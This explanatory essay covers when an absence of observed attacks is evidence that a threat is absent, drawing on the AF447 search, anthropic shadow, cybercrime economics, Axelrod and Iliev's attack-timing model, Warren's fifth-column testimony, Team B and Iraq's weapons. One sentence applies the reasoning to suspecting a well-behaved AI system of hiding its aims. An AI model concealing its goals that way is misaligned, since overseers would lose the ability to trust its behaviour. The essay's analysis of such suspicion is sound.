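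The French investigators then asked a team of statisticians to work out where the wreck was most likely to be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team treated each failed search as evidence. They estimated that the ships had a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 metres, and that a beacon had an 80% chance of surviving a crash. The chance of hearing at least one of the two beacons was therefore 92% if they survived or failed independently, and 72% if they always survived or failed together. The team gave the second possibility three quarters of the weight, which made the overall chance 77%. Places the ships had covered therefore kept only 23% of their earlier probability relative to places they had not covered.

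The team still had doubts about the beacons, so it also drew a second map that assumed both had failed. In 2011, a new search began near the aircraft's last known position and within a week found the wreck, which lay in a high-probability part of the second map. The ships had passed within range of the wreck two years earlier. Investigators recovered one beacon, and it made no sound when they connected it to a fully charged battery.

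One surprise does not prove that 77% was a bad estimate. But Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, agrees that the team should have calculated the probabilities of beacon failure and of each location together, instead of drawing two maps. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 60% chance that the wreck is in the area the ships covered and a 20% chance that both beacons are dead. If the beacons work and are in range, the ships have a 90% chance of hearing them. When the ships hear nothing, the chance that the wreck is in that area falls to 30% and the chance that the beacons are dead rises to 35%. If a sonar search that is 90% reliable then covers half of the remaining probability outside that area and finds nothing, these figures rise to 43% and 42%, so a failed search elsewhere is also evidence that the beacons are dead.

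Stone and colleagues were more cautious about the search for floating debris. Aircraft had taken almost six days to find any, which seemed unlikely if the search had worked as they assumed. They therefore allowed a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for unknown reasons, so the failure to find debris could not reduce the weight of any location by more than 30% before they rescaled the probabilities. Analysts of threats could make a similar allowance. If they have good independent reasons to expect attacks and see none, they should become more doubtful about both the threat and their ability to detect it.

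### Threats that would leave no observers

Nobody could record a disaster that killed everyone, so no historical record contains one. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that estimates based on the historical record therefore understate the risk of such disasters. The paper attributes this to an "observation selection effect", a bias that arises because the person reasoning could not have observed some of the possible outcomes.

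In their simplest model, a huge volcanic eruption happens in a given period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Among histories in which people are still alive afterwards, the share that contain an eruption is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this is 1/11, or 9%, so survivors would find eruptions in their past 5.5 times less often than the true probability implies. As Q approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no reason for confidence in estimates of events that would certainly kill everyone.

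"Anthropic Shadow" (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the historical record understates how often catastrophes happen if they would have left nobody to observe them. The paper applies this argument to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and giant solar flares. It also uses it against a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe because more energetic cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth for about 4.5 billion years without destroying it. The paper suggests that the bias is smaller where scientists can use evidence from elsewhere, such as explosions in other galaxies.

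Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. He argues that what you should believe depends on the evidence you have, not on whether you could have had different evidence. That evidence includes people's survival, which is much more likely if eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that this cancels out the bias, so the observed frequency of eruptions is a reliable guide to the true one if the record is long enough.

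To see how the two effects combine, suppose people have survived 11 periods with one eruption, and Q is 0.1. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is 1/2 or 1/11.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Humanity survived all 11 periods | 281 to 1 for the lower chance |
| There was only one eruption, given that humanity survived | 3.9 to 1 for the higher chance |
| Both together | 72 to 1 for the lower chance |

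The factor of 5.5 comes from considering only the middle row. Thomas compares this mistake to ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a medical test.

Thomas argues that our survival does not distort the evidence, using the example of Jill, a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill estimates the rate of volcanic eruptions from the Earth's history in the ordinary way. A human with the same records differs from her only in knowing "I am the human" instead of "I am the Martian", and Thomas sees no reason why that should change the estimate.

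An extinction also differs from an invisible attack, although the chance of detecting either is zero. After an invisible attack, people are still there to observe silence, so silence is equally likely with or without the attack. An extinction makes that observation less likely because it leaves nobody to look back on a quiet history.

Thomas's argument does rely on a disputed assumption about how to reason when the number of people who ever exist depends on the event in question. Rose (2024), in a forum post also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, found the argument persuasive, and two commenters tested it on rival theories. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 50% or 10%. After one year of survival, the probability of the higher risk falls to 36% by ordinary reasoning. Trammell, one of the commenters, found that the two best-known theories also give 36% in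 an example with one planet. The other, Lukas Finnveden, then found that one of these theories gives 39% if there is a second inhabited planet. Trammell thinks that even this difference comes from a separate puzzle about the number of observers, and that nobody defends a theory on which survival is no evidence at all.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, study what the existence of life on Earth implies about life elsewhere. They too recommend using all the evidence one has, while allowing that this evidence could have been different. Their main conclusions hold whichever observers one counts, as long as the group is large enough.

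If Thomas is right, a long history without extinction is good evidence that natural extinction risks are low. He cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall that humanity's 200,000 years of survival favour a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100 million over one of about 1 in 14,000 by roughly a million to one. The record cannot show that the risk is zero, just as 1,000 tails in a row cannot show that a coin never lands heads.

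Survivorship bias is still a problem when someone selects only the survivors from a larger group. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten 100-year-olds on a Mediterranean diet. None of them has died of a heart attack, but that isn't evidence that the diet is healthy, because the researcher would have found such people even if it weren't. If the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence. Similarly, a survey of existing companies would miss any that a cyberattack had put out of business.

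The long record is also much less reassuring about dangers that people have created recently. Humanity has been exposed to nuclear weapons for only about 80 of its 200,000 years.

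## Would a capable attacker have struck by now?

Even a complete record of attacks is reassuring only if a real attacker would probably have struck by now. Most opportunities to do harm go unused, even where nobody doubts that attackers exist. For example, criminals are constantly at work online and most internet users ignore most security advice, yet most users escape regular harm. But people who treat an absence of attacks as evidence often assume that an attacker would have struck, because opportunities are so common.

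Herley, in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, thinks this depends partly on how many attackers there are relative to users. Computer security experts often start by imagining one determined attacker who will try every method against one user, so the user has to block them all. With two billion people online, there cannot be such an attacker for each of them. Even if there were two million cybercriminals, about a third as many as there are software developers in the world, there would be 1,000 users for each one.

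### Attacks that do not pay

The other part of the explanation is cost. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, argue that an attacker who targets millions of users has to make a profit on average, not just in one favourable case. For example, some people use their dog's name as a bank password, so a criminal who learned the name could occasionally empty an account. But learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

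Suppose an attacker spends $1 researching each target, and one target in 1,000 yields $500. The average yield is 50 cents, so the attacker loses an average of 50 cents per target, even though one in 1,000 is very profitable. If research costs 10 cents instead, the attacker makes an average of 40 cents per target.

The attacker could also avoid the loss by working out in advance which targets will be profitable. At $1 each, the attacker needs one target in 500 to be profitable to break even, so a free clue that is just over twice as common among profitable targets as among the rest would be enough. But in Herley's own example, where one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the clue must be 500 times as common among the profitable ones. A positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common in women who have breast cancer as in women who do not,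 and doctors had decades of data to help them improve the test. A criminal has to find many victims before learning what they have in common.

The absence of observed attacks is more reassuring for ordinary users than for banks. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) says that attackers who have to work on each target separately need to see which targets are valuable, and need a few targets to hold most of the value. A large company may meet both conditions.

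Criminals also have to turn access into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs an accomplice to receive the money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each accomplice is useful only once or twice. According to Herley, this is why stolen bank passwords sell for a tiny fraction of the balance in the account. He only briefly mentions ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and says it works best against people without good backups. It has since become a large criminal business because criminals found a better way to collect money from people who had been vulnerable all along.

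If attacks are absent because they cost too much, their absence is therefore reassuring only while the cost stays high. In the worked example, the cost of research could fall from $1 to 51 cents a target without making any attack worthwhile. At 49 cents, attacking everyone becomes profitable. The years before the change would give no warning of it, and they would not count as exposure to the new conditions. Anyone relying on this explanation should track what an attack costs, especially if AI or another technology is making the research cheaper.

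Herley's argument covers only attackers who want money. A terrorist group or a government may be willing to make a loss.

### Few people willing and able

Mueller thinks a shortage of attackers explains the lack of terrorist attacks. In his lead essay for a 2006 debate, which appears in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, he points out that the United States has 590,000 highway bridges, 80,000 dams and 2 million miles of pipeline. Nobody can guard more than a small fraction of these. If there were many capable terrorists in the country, some should have found something to attack.

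As a rough calculation, if each of the 5,000 terrorists and supporters in the 2002 intelligence estimates had only a one in 1,000 chance of carrying out an attack in a given year, there would be five attacks a year on average, and the chance of five years without any would be about 1 in 70 billion. With ten such people instead of 5,000, the chance would be 95%. The lack of attacks therefore all but rules out thousands of people who were even slightly ready to attack, but it barely counts against there being ten.

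To explain why so few were willing, Mueller cites the political scientist Fawaz Gerges, who found that most jihadists wanted to fight governments in Muslim countries and thought that attacking the United States endangered their whole movement. Tens of thousands of volunteers went to Afghanistan to fight the Soviet army after 1979, but very few went to fight the Americans in 2001. In Jordan, the share of people with a lot of confidence in bin Laden fell from 25% to less than 1% after terrorists bombed a hotel wedding there in 2005. Mueller concedes that the Iraq war made more people hate the United States, but people can hate a country without seeing any point in bombing it.

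People who were willing to attack often lacked the ability. In *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks?*, Schneier (2010) says that the attack itself is the easiest part, and that the hard part is bringing together people, a plan and materials without anyone making a mistake or informing the police. Most of the plotters the authorities had caught in the United States were amateurs with no link to al Qaeda's leaders. In 2016, Mueller and Stewart cited an analysis of major plots against the West since 9/11, which found that al Qaeda's central organisation had commanded only two, both of which failed.

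Clark Kent Ervin, a former inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, replied to Mueller in *I'd Rather Err on the Side of the Believers* (2006). He said that the FBI's secret report showed only that the bureau could not find any sleeper cells, which might mean that it was bad at looking. This is a fair point about the probability of detection. But Mueller notes that governments working with the United States had rounded up thousands of apparent terrorists abroad. Investigators could evidently find terrorists where there were some, although the FBI may have been less competent than its partners.

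Ervin also stressed that bin Laden still intended to attack, and that British police had just foiled a plot to blow up several airliners with liquid explosives. The plot is better evidence than bin Laden's statements, because it involved people who were trying to carry out an attack. It also suggests that good police work partly explains the absence of attacks. In the same year the journalist Jacob Weisberg, quoted in The Week's *Five Years Later*, credited the crackdown after 9/11 with wrecking al Qaeda as a centralised organisation. If he was right, ending the crackdown could allow the number of attackers to rise again.

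Finally, Ervin said he would rather overestimate the threat, because being wrong in that direction does much less harm. That argument bears on how much to spend on security, not on how likely an attack is. The historian Timothy Naftali, in *Misunderstanding the Threat* (2006), doubts that overestimating does so little harm. He thinks the United States exaggerated the Soviet threat for most of the Cold War, and that the resulting military budgets and public fear may have prolonged the conflict.

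The calculation with 5,000 people assumes that they act independently, a weakness that none of these replies mentions. If they all take orders from one leadership that has decided to wait, 5,000 people are no more likely to have attacked than ten.

### Waiting for the right moment

An attacker has a good reason to wait if an attack can work only once. Robert Axelrod's *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979) studies this problem through the examples of double agents, broken codes and secret weapons. A double agent who passes on an important lie will probably lose the enemy's trust when the lie comes out, so it may be better to save the agent for a moment when a lie would matter more. Britain's double agents in the Second World War fed Germany a great deal of accurate information before helping to mislead it about the D-Day landings.

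Axelrod illustrates the choice with a dice game in which a player pays to stay in while waiting for a good roll. A player who accepts the first roll wins $7 on average. Waiting for a three or better raises this to $8.25, and waiting for a four or better gives $8, but insisting on a six loses $3. These figures fit a game in which acting wins twice the number rolled, in dollars, and waiting costs the number rolled. A player holding out for a six fails five times on average, at an average cost of $3 each, and so pays $15 to win $12.

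In 2014 Axelrod and Iliev adapted the model to computer attacks. Their attacker has a way into a target's computers and decides each year whether to use it. The attacker knows how much is at stake this year, but knows only the odds for future years. Two probabilities describe the risk of losing the way in:

- **Stealth** is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker uses it now.
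- **Persistence** is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker does not use it now.

The attacker chooses a threshold and strikes whenever the stakes reach it. Write q for the chance that they do so in a given year, G for the average gain when they do, s for Stealth and p for Persistence. A gain next year is worth only w times as much as the same gain today, where w is typically about 0.9. The value V of having the way in is then

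V = q(G + wsV) + (1 − q)wpV

The first term covers years in which the attacker strikes, gains G and may be able to strike again. The second covers years in which the attacker waits and may still have the way in afterwards. Collecting the terms in V gives

V = qG / [1 − wp + qw(p − s)]

Suppose a die decides the stakes each year, so that they are equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6. If the attacker strikes on a four or more, q is 1/2 and G is 5. With Persistence of 1, Stealth of 0.5 and w of 0.9, the value is 2.5/0.325, or 7.69. Axelrod and Iliev calculate the value of every threshold in this way, keeping Stealth at half of Persistence. These are some of their results, with the best policy for each level of Persistence in bold:

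| Attacker strikes on | Persistence 0.1 | Persistence 0.6 | Persistence 0.8 | Persistence 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any roll | **3.66** | 4.79 | 5.47 | 6.36 |
| 2 or more | 3.52 | **4.87** | 5.75 | 7.02 |
| 3 or more | 3.19 | 4.69 | **5.77** | 7.50 |
| 4 or more | 2.68 | 4.20 | 5.43 | **7.69** |
| 5 or more | 1.98 | 3.33 | 4.58 | 7.33 |
| 6 only | 1.09 | 1.98 | 2.94 | 5.71 |

An attacker who will probably lose their way in by next year should use it immediately, while one who can keep it indefinitely should wait for a four.

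Stealth has the opposite effect. In a second table, Axelrod and Iliev fix Persistence at 0.8 and vary Stealth. The best threshold is three when Stealth is 0.4 or less, two when it is 0.5 or 0.6, and one when it is 0.7 or more. An attacker who can strike without being noticed has little to lose by striking often. Attackers therefore have the most reason to wait when their first strike would be obvious, so a lack of visible attacks is weakest as evidence against attacks that everyone would see.

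Real flaws can persist for years. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study of the Chrome and Firefox browsers in which other people independently rediscovered only about 3% to 5% of the known flaws over three years. But the more people search for flaws, the sooner someone else finds and reports the one an attacker is saving, so a growing market for zero-days should make attackers less patient.

### How long would a patient enemy stay quiet?

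International crises vary in importance much more than the faces of a die vary in value, so Axelrod and Iliev change the payoffs to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. This worked example uses those payoffs, with w at 0.9, Persistence at 1.0 and Stealth at 0.1. The enemy can keep an unused weapon indefinitely but will almost certainly lose it by using it.

| Enemy strikes when the stakes are | Value to the enemy | Chance of 5 quiet years |
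|---|---|---|
| 32 only | 22.7 | 40% |
| 16 or 32 | 21.6 | 13% |
| 8 or more | 18.5 | 3% |
| Anything | 11.5 | 0% |

The enemy's best policy is to strike only on the top roll. The chance of five years without a top roll is (5/6)^5, or 40%, so five quiet years are unsurprising even if the enemy is fully capable. Someone who began with even odds that such an enemy exists should still put the probability at 29% afterwards.

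But the second-best policy is worth only 5% less to the enemy, and under it the chance of five quiet years is 13%. The same person would end up 12% sure. A small miscalculation or a little impatience by the enemy therefore greatly changes what an observer should infer. Twenty quiet years would be much stronger evidence, because even an enemy who waits for the top roll has less than a 3% chance of staying quiet that long.

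These figures assume that the observer does not know what the stakes were, but observers often do. If there was no serious crisis in the five years, a capable enemy following the best policy was certain to stay quiet, so the lack of attacks is no evidence that the enemy is incapable. If there was a crisis worth 32 and the enemy still did nothing, the observer can rule out a capable enemy following that policy. For a patient enemy, exposure is therefore the number of occasions worth a strike, and the quiet years between them hardly count.

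### Criminals, terrorists and states

A stolen credit card is worth about the same to a criminal in any year. Axelrod and Iliev show that when the stakes are constant, the best policy is to attack as soon as possible and for as long as possible, since waiting won't bring a better opportunity. The absence of observed attacks by criminals is therefore strong evidence that they cannot carry out an attack or could not profit from it. Suppose you start by thinking there is a 50% chance that a gang has a profitable way into a bank. Even if there is a 20% chance that nobody would notice the theft, a year with no observed theft should lower your estimate to 17%.

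States are at the other extreme, because most of a secret weapon's value may come from using it in a war that has not begun. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging one's vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low or moderate. Axelrod wrote in a 1979 paper that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting their opponents when the stakes become large.

It is less clear whether terrorists would wait. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that a group bent on causing harm may see the stakes as fairly constant, which supports Mueller's view that al Qaeda had no reason to bide its time. Schneier partly disagrees. He thinks that after 9/11, al Qaeda needed something equally spectacular to impress its supporters, so small attacks on obscure targets no longer served its purposes. If so, the absence of small attacks is weak evidence about whether a group is preparing a large one. Mueller suggests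 that terrorists might frighten more people by bombing an ordinary town like Peoria, Illinois, because everyone would then feel at risk. But the inference depends on what the terrorists believed, even if they were wrong.

### Doubts about the models

Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to four cases, none of which involved patient waiting. They judge that the attackers behind Stuxnet had reason to act quickly. Iran seems to have hastily prepared its 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco to show that it was not passive. China spied on American companies when the stakes were not particularly high, perhaps because it expected that some targets would not notice for years.

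The fourth case is the best test of patience, and China was impatient. In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with a Japanese patrol ship. China then stopped exporting rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. It controlled 97% of the world's exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. But other countries then invested in their own production, so China could not use the same threat as effectively again. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have waited for a more important dispute.

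The four cases show that governments don't always follow the best policy, so the fact that patience would be rational is not enough reason to assume that a quiet enemy is waiting. But four cases are too few to show that attackers are usually impatient, especially since a list of attacks leaves out any attacker who is still waiting.

Some of the assumptions also make waiting look better or worse than it is. In both models, the stakes vary at random, outside the attacker's control. But a government planning an invasion decides when the stakes will be high, so its silence beforehand depends on its own timetable. An observer who counts past crises will miss this. Axelrod also ignores risk aversion and the chance that the attacker will run out of money while waiting. An intelligence chief who fears losing a valuable source, or who needs a success before the next budget, may act earlier than is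 optimal in the model.

According to the 1979 paper, a long peace makes waiting riskier if a secret is equally likely to leak in any year, crisis or not, because the secret may be lost before anything important happens. Attackers would then have a reason to use some of their resources in peacetime, so an absence of peacetime attacks would be better evidence than the worked example suggests.

In the 2014 model, the defender does little except perhaps find the flaw. Real defenders can change passwords, replace equipment and search for intruders, and attackers can anticipate this. Rivest and his colleagues (2012) model this contest as a game called FlipIt, in which an attacker takes over a system from time to time and the defender does not immediately know. A defender who regularly resets a system lowers the attacker's Persistence even without discovering an attack. This should push an attacker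 to strike sooner, so the absence of attacks is more informative for a well-maintained system than for one that nobody has touched for years.

### Deterrence

A capable attacker with something to gain now may still hold back for fear of retaliation. Axelrod and Iliev leave deterrence out of their model and list it as a subject for future research. In the simplest account, the expected penalty is the harm from retaliation multiplied by the chance that the victim correctly identifies the attacker. Suppose a state would gain 10 from an attack and lose 40 from retaliation. It holds back if the chance of identification is 50%, because the expected penalty is 20, but attacks if the chance is 20%, because the expected penalty falls to 8.

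A completely deterred state will not attack, whatever its capabilities, so the absence of an attack is no evidence about what it can do. An observer can infer only that an attack did not seem worth the consequences. That may be reassuring while the consequences stay the same, but it would be dangerous to conclude that the state is harmless and stop preparing to identify or punish an attack.

Deterrence also makes patient enemies look more patient. In the worked example with payoffs from 1 to 32, subtracting an expected penalty of 20 from each payoff leaves only the 32 worth striking for. With a penalty of 40, the enemy never strikes. An observer would struggle to tell whether such an enemy was deterred, was waiting for a bigger payoff or had no weapon. Evidence about capability has to come from elsewhere, such as intelligence about weapons programmes or intrusions that have not yet done harm.

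War can remove both reasons for restraint at once. The stakes are then as high as they will ever be, and a country already being bombed has less to fear from retaliation. Even Mueller warned in 2006 that Iran might retaliate against American interests around the world if the United States attacked it. Iran's restraint until then could not show what it would do once attacked.

Fear can also undermine deterrence without any change in what either side could gain. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) analyses two rivals who each worry that the other may strike first. Each side's fear gives the other a reason to strike first, which gives the first side more to fear. Schelling asks whether this could happen even to two rational players who understand the situation. If it can, two countries could leave each other alone for decades and still be at serious risk of war during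 a brief crisis.

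## Can silence itself be a sign of danger?

A lack of attacks is less reassuring if an enemy might be waiting, and some people even treat it as evidence that an attack is coming. In February 1942, Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, told a congressional committee that people of Japanese descent might sabotage the state's factories and military bases. Nobody had reported any such sabotage in the ten weeks since the attack on Pearl Harbor. In the transcript of the hearings, *National Defense Migration*, Warren (1942) called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". It convinced him that the saboteurs had chosen a later date and that California was approaching an "invisible deadline". The committee's chairman suggested that saboteurs would be fools to reveal themselves before Japan attacked the coast, and Warren agreed.

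Warren was also suspicious of the lack of informants. He had asked about 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever told them about disloyal activity, and all said no. He found this almost unbelievable, because Germans and Italians often gave such information. But Japanese residents would have had nothing to report if they knew of no disloyalty.

Two days before Warren spoke, President Roosevelt had signed the order that allowed the army to remove Japanese Americans, so the testimony did not cause the order. But General John DeWitt, who commanded the defence of the West Coast, had already made the same argument in his recommendation to the Secretary of War. He wrote that the absence of sabotage was "a disturbing and confirming indication" that it would happen. *Personal Justice Denied*, the 1982 report of a federal commission, calls this argument about as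 vicious and unprofessional as military reasoning could be. The government also had better evidence than the absence of sabotage, because the US attorney general had told Roosevelt on February 17 that the FBI had no evidence of planned sabotage.

The army removed about 120,000 people from their homes without reviewing their cases individually, and many spent the war in camps behind barbed wire. The Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians found no documented act of sabotage or espionage by a Japanese American on the West Coast. Warren later became Chief Justice of the United States. In a passage Higgins quotes, he wrote that his testimony was "not in keeping with our American concept of freedom".

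### Evidence has to cut both ways

In *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, discusses Warren's argument that the lack of sabotage was a sign of a "fifth column", or hidden group of saboteurs. Such a group might delay its attacks, but sabotage is even less likely if the group doesn't exist. Seeing no sabotage should therefore have made Warren less confident that there was a fifth column.

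The same rule lay behind Sober's fossil example, and a short formula shows why it holds. Write H for "the threat is real" and E for "an attack happens". Then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E)

Your present probability that the threat is real is a weighted average of the probability you would hold after seeing an attack and the one you would hold after seeing none. An average lies between the numbers that go into it, so if an attack would raise your probability, the absence of an attack must lower it.

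For example, suppose Warren had begun with a 20% probability that there was a fifth column, and thought there was a 30% chance of sabotage within ten weeks if it existed and a 1% chance if it did not. Sabotage would have raised his probability to 88%, so the absence of sabotage should have lowered it to 15%. If he thought a fifth column would lie low, he might have reduced the 30% to 1%. The absence of sabotage would then not have been evidence either way, and he should have stayed at 20%.

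Warren's argument may seem persuasive because the quiet does support one part of it. In this worked example, a fifth column could be either patient or impatient:

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of no sabotage | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fifth column | 80% | 100% | 88% |
| Impatient fifth column | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Patient fifth column | 10% | 100% | 11% |

If there is a fifth column, the chance that it is patient rises from 50% to 91%. Someone who assumes the fifth column exists will notice only this change and become increasingly convinced that the enemy is disciplined. But the chance that a fifth column exists falls from 20% to 12%.

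### When silence should raise suspicion

Silence can be evidence of a threat when harmless events are common and someone plotting an attack would suppress them. A company whose computers normally record dozens of failed logins a day should worry if the records stop, because an intruder may have turned off logging.

Suppose that minor incidents happen in 30% of months when there is no plot, but in only 5% of months when there is one, because the plotters are careful not to attract attention. A quiet month is then 1.36 times as likely with a plot as without one (95% versus 70%). An incident is six times as likely without a plot, which is enough to offset the evidence from almost six quiet months. Someone who starts out 20% sure of a plot should be 25% sure after a quiet month and 4% sure after a month with an incident.

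Anyone who finds silence alarming for this reason must also find minor incidents reassuring. Warren agreed that sporadic sabotage would have put the authorities on alert and so prevented a serious attack. But he probably would not have trusted Japanese Americans more if one of them had cut a power line. He also gave no evidence that minor sabotage had been common before, so there was nothing for a plot to suppress.

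It is best to estimate the two rates before looking at what happened, because afterwards it is easy to pick figures that make any outcome look suspicious. The same applies to someone who suspects a well-behaved AI system of hiding its aims.

### Team B and the missing submarine detectors

In 1976, the US government asked a group of outside experts, known as Team B, whether the intelligence could support a more threatening view of Soviet aims than the official estimates gave. The organisers deliberately chose people who already held that view.

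One of the disputes was about American missile submarines, which stay safe by hiding in the open ocean. The official estimate of 1975 gave the Soviet Union little chance of learning to find and track them within ten years. Team B objected in *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) that the Soviets had spent heavily on ways of detecting submarines without using sound, for example by their wakes. Given this spending, Team B found "the absence of a deployed system by this time" difficult to understand. It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some systems, and called it illogical to predict that they would have no success.

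An obvious alternative is that the methods did not work. Suppose there was a 30% chance that the research had produced a working system, and a 50% chance that American intelligence would have seen such a system. Seeing none should then lower the 30% to 18%. Team B also argued that American agencies had limited ability to understand the evidence on these methods. If the chance of seeing a working system was only 10%, the probability would fall only to 28%. However poor the intelligence was, the failure to see a system could not push the probability above 30%. Heavy spending is a good reason to start with a higher figure, but a lack of visible results is still not evidence that the research succeeded.

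The CIA's internal review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), concluded that Team B had "asserted, not documented" its alternative view. Team B had accused the agencies of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. The review rejected this charge for the anti-submarine estimates, which it said came from analysis. But it accepted the charge in other areas and agreed that the agencies had underestimated the growth of Soviet missile forces in the late 1960s. Team B therefore had good reason to distrust the official estimates, even though this argument was bad.

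The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) found that the choice of Team B's members had predetermined the outcome. It did not judge whose estimates were correct. Team B's inference would have been unsound even if a secret detector had later been discovered, because failing to see a detector was not evidence that one existed.

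### Iraq's missing weapons

American officials made a similar argument before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. They believed that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons, and United Nations inspectors had returned in November 2002 to look for them. In January 2003 Donald Rumsfeld, the US defense secretary, said that the failure to find new evidence could itself be evidence that Iraq was not cooperating. In February the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that his teams had carried out more than 400 unannounced inspections and found no such weapons, only a small number of empty chemical munitions.

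This inference is valid for someone certain that the weapons exist, because if inspectors can't find weapons that exist, somebody is probably hiding them. But someone that certain cannot learn from any inspection whether the weapons exist, which was the main question. Concluding that a fifth column must be patient without asking whether there is one is the same mistake.

Officials had good reasons not to be very reassured by the inspections. Iraq is a large country, and it had admitted to having had an offensive biological weapons programme only in 1995, after four years of inspections. Suppose an official was 90% sure that Iraq had weapons and thought the inspectors had a 30% chance of finding them by February if they existed. Finding none should have lowered the official's confidence only to 86%. If the inspectors had a 70% chance, it should have fallen to 73%. Either way, the official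 could reasonably have stayed worried, but the failure to find weapons was no reason to become more confident that they existed.

The most informative inspections were probably at sites that intelligence agencies had suggested, because the agencies most expected to find something there. Blix later said that his teams had found anything at only three of these sites, and no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. This was evidence that the weapons didn't exist and that the sources that had persuaded officials to be 90% sure were unreliable. After the invasion, an American-led team searched the country and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its stockpile of chemical weapons in 1991.

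### Claims that no observation can refute

Warren said nobody knew when the sabotage would come. Because he gave no date, no number of quiet years could have proved him wrong. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, shows that much ordinary security advice has the same problem.

Herley starts with the claim that somebody will eventually guess a six-character password. A correct guess would prove the claim true, but no observation can prove it false, because somebody might still guess the password later. Herley has used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident.

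He then extends this to claims that a precaution is necessary. To refute the claim that only passwords of more than 40 characters are secure, you would have to find a shorter password that is secure, meaning one that nobody will ever guess. Although you can observe that a password has been guessed, no observation can show that it never will be, so you can never identify this counterexample. The same reasoning applies to any other precaution.

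Saying only that a precaution "improves" security doesn't help much. If people who take it fare no better than people who don't, its defenders can still say that it will matter one day. Lifeboats make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. Attackers may also be using an easier method for now, or the attack may be so rare that a study would have to follow millions of people for years to detect any benefit.

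Redefining "insecure" to mean that an attack *can* happen, rather than that it will, does not solve the problem either, because nobody can observe that an attack is impossible. Mathematicians can prove that a system is secure only by making assumptions about what attackers can do. A successful attack may show that they underestimated attackers, but no observation will ever show that they were too pessimistic in assuming, for example, that attackers can steal a file of passwords.

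Herley argues that precautions therefore accumulate. A new attack, or the idea of one, can justify adding a precaution, but no observation can justify removing one. Together, the precautions may be impossible to follow. Someone with 100 accounts who used a different strong password for each would have to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi. Users also cannot tell which precautions matter most. Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts who disagreed widely about which advice was important.

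### Deadlines, conditions and lost probability

A deadline makes these claims testable again. "Somebody will guess this password within five years" is false if nobody has guessed it after five years. Herley's own partial solution is to state the conditions under which a precaution should make a visible difference. Lifeboats should make a difference when a ship sinks, so we can test them by comparing how many passengers survive on sinking ships with and without them. The condition has to be precise, because the test can't take place unless someone can show that the condition held. Herley complains that a phrase like "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is so vague that nobody can ever show this convincingly.

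Warren did agree that sabotage would accompany an attack on the coast. Two days after he testified, a Japanese submarine shelled the Ellwood oil field near Santa Barbara, which his written statement listed as having Japanese residents nearby. Most Japanese Americans had not yet left the coast, but no documented sabotage accompanied the attack. This was only weak evidence against him, because he had in mind a major raid rather than a single submarine. But it was a better test than the ten quiet weeks, because his theory gave saboteurs a reason to act during an attack.

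A claim that has no deadline and that nobody can refute may still become less probable, or less worrying. Suppose you think the yearly chance that somebody guesses a password is equally likely to be 20%, 5% or 0.5%. In all three cases, somebody will guess it eventually. After 15 years in which nobody has, the probabilities of the three rates are about 2%, 32% and 65%. Your estimate of the yearly risk has fallen from 8.5% to 2.4%, although you are still sure that somebody will eventually guess the password. Most decisions depend on the yearly risk, because a precaution has to be worth taking this year.

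People also often disagree about what would refute a theory. Herley and van Oorschot concede this in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, though they think security researchers should take refutation more seriously. Even Karl Popper, the philosopher who made refutability the mark of science, first said that Darwin's theory was untestable and later changed his mind.

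Schneier (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, calls Herley's conclusion "both true and not true". He agrees that it is easier to demand that all airline passengers take off their shoes than to show that they needn't. But he thinks analysts can still estimate and compare how much security each measure provides for its cost, although this is "more of an art than a science". Herley agreed, but replied that such comparisons achieve little if people can always dismiss a lack of benefit by imagining a more determined attacker.

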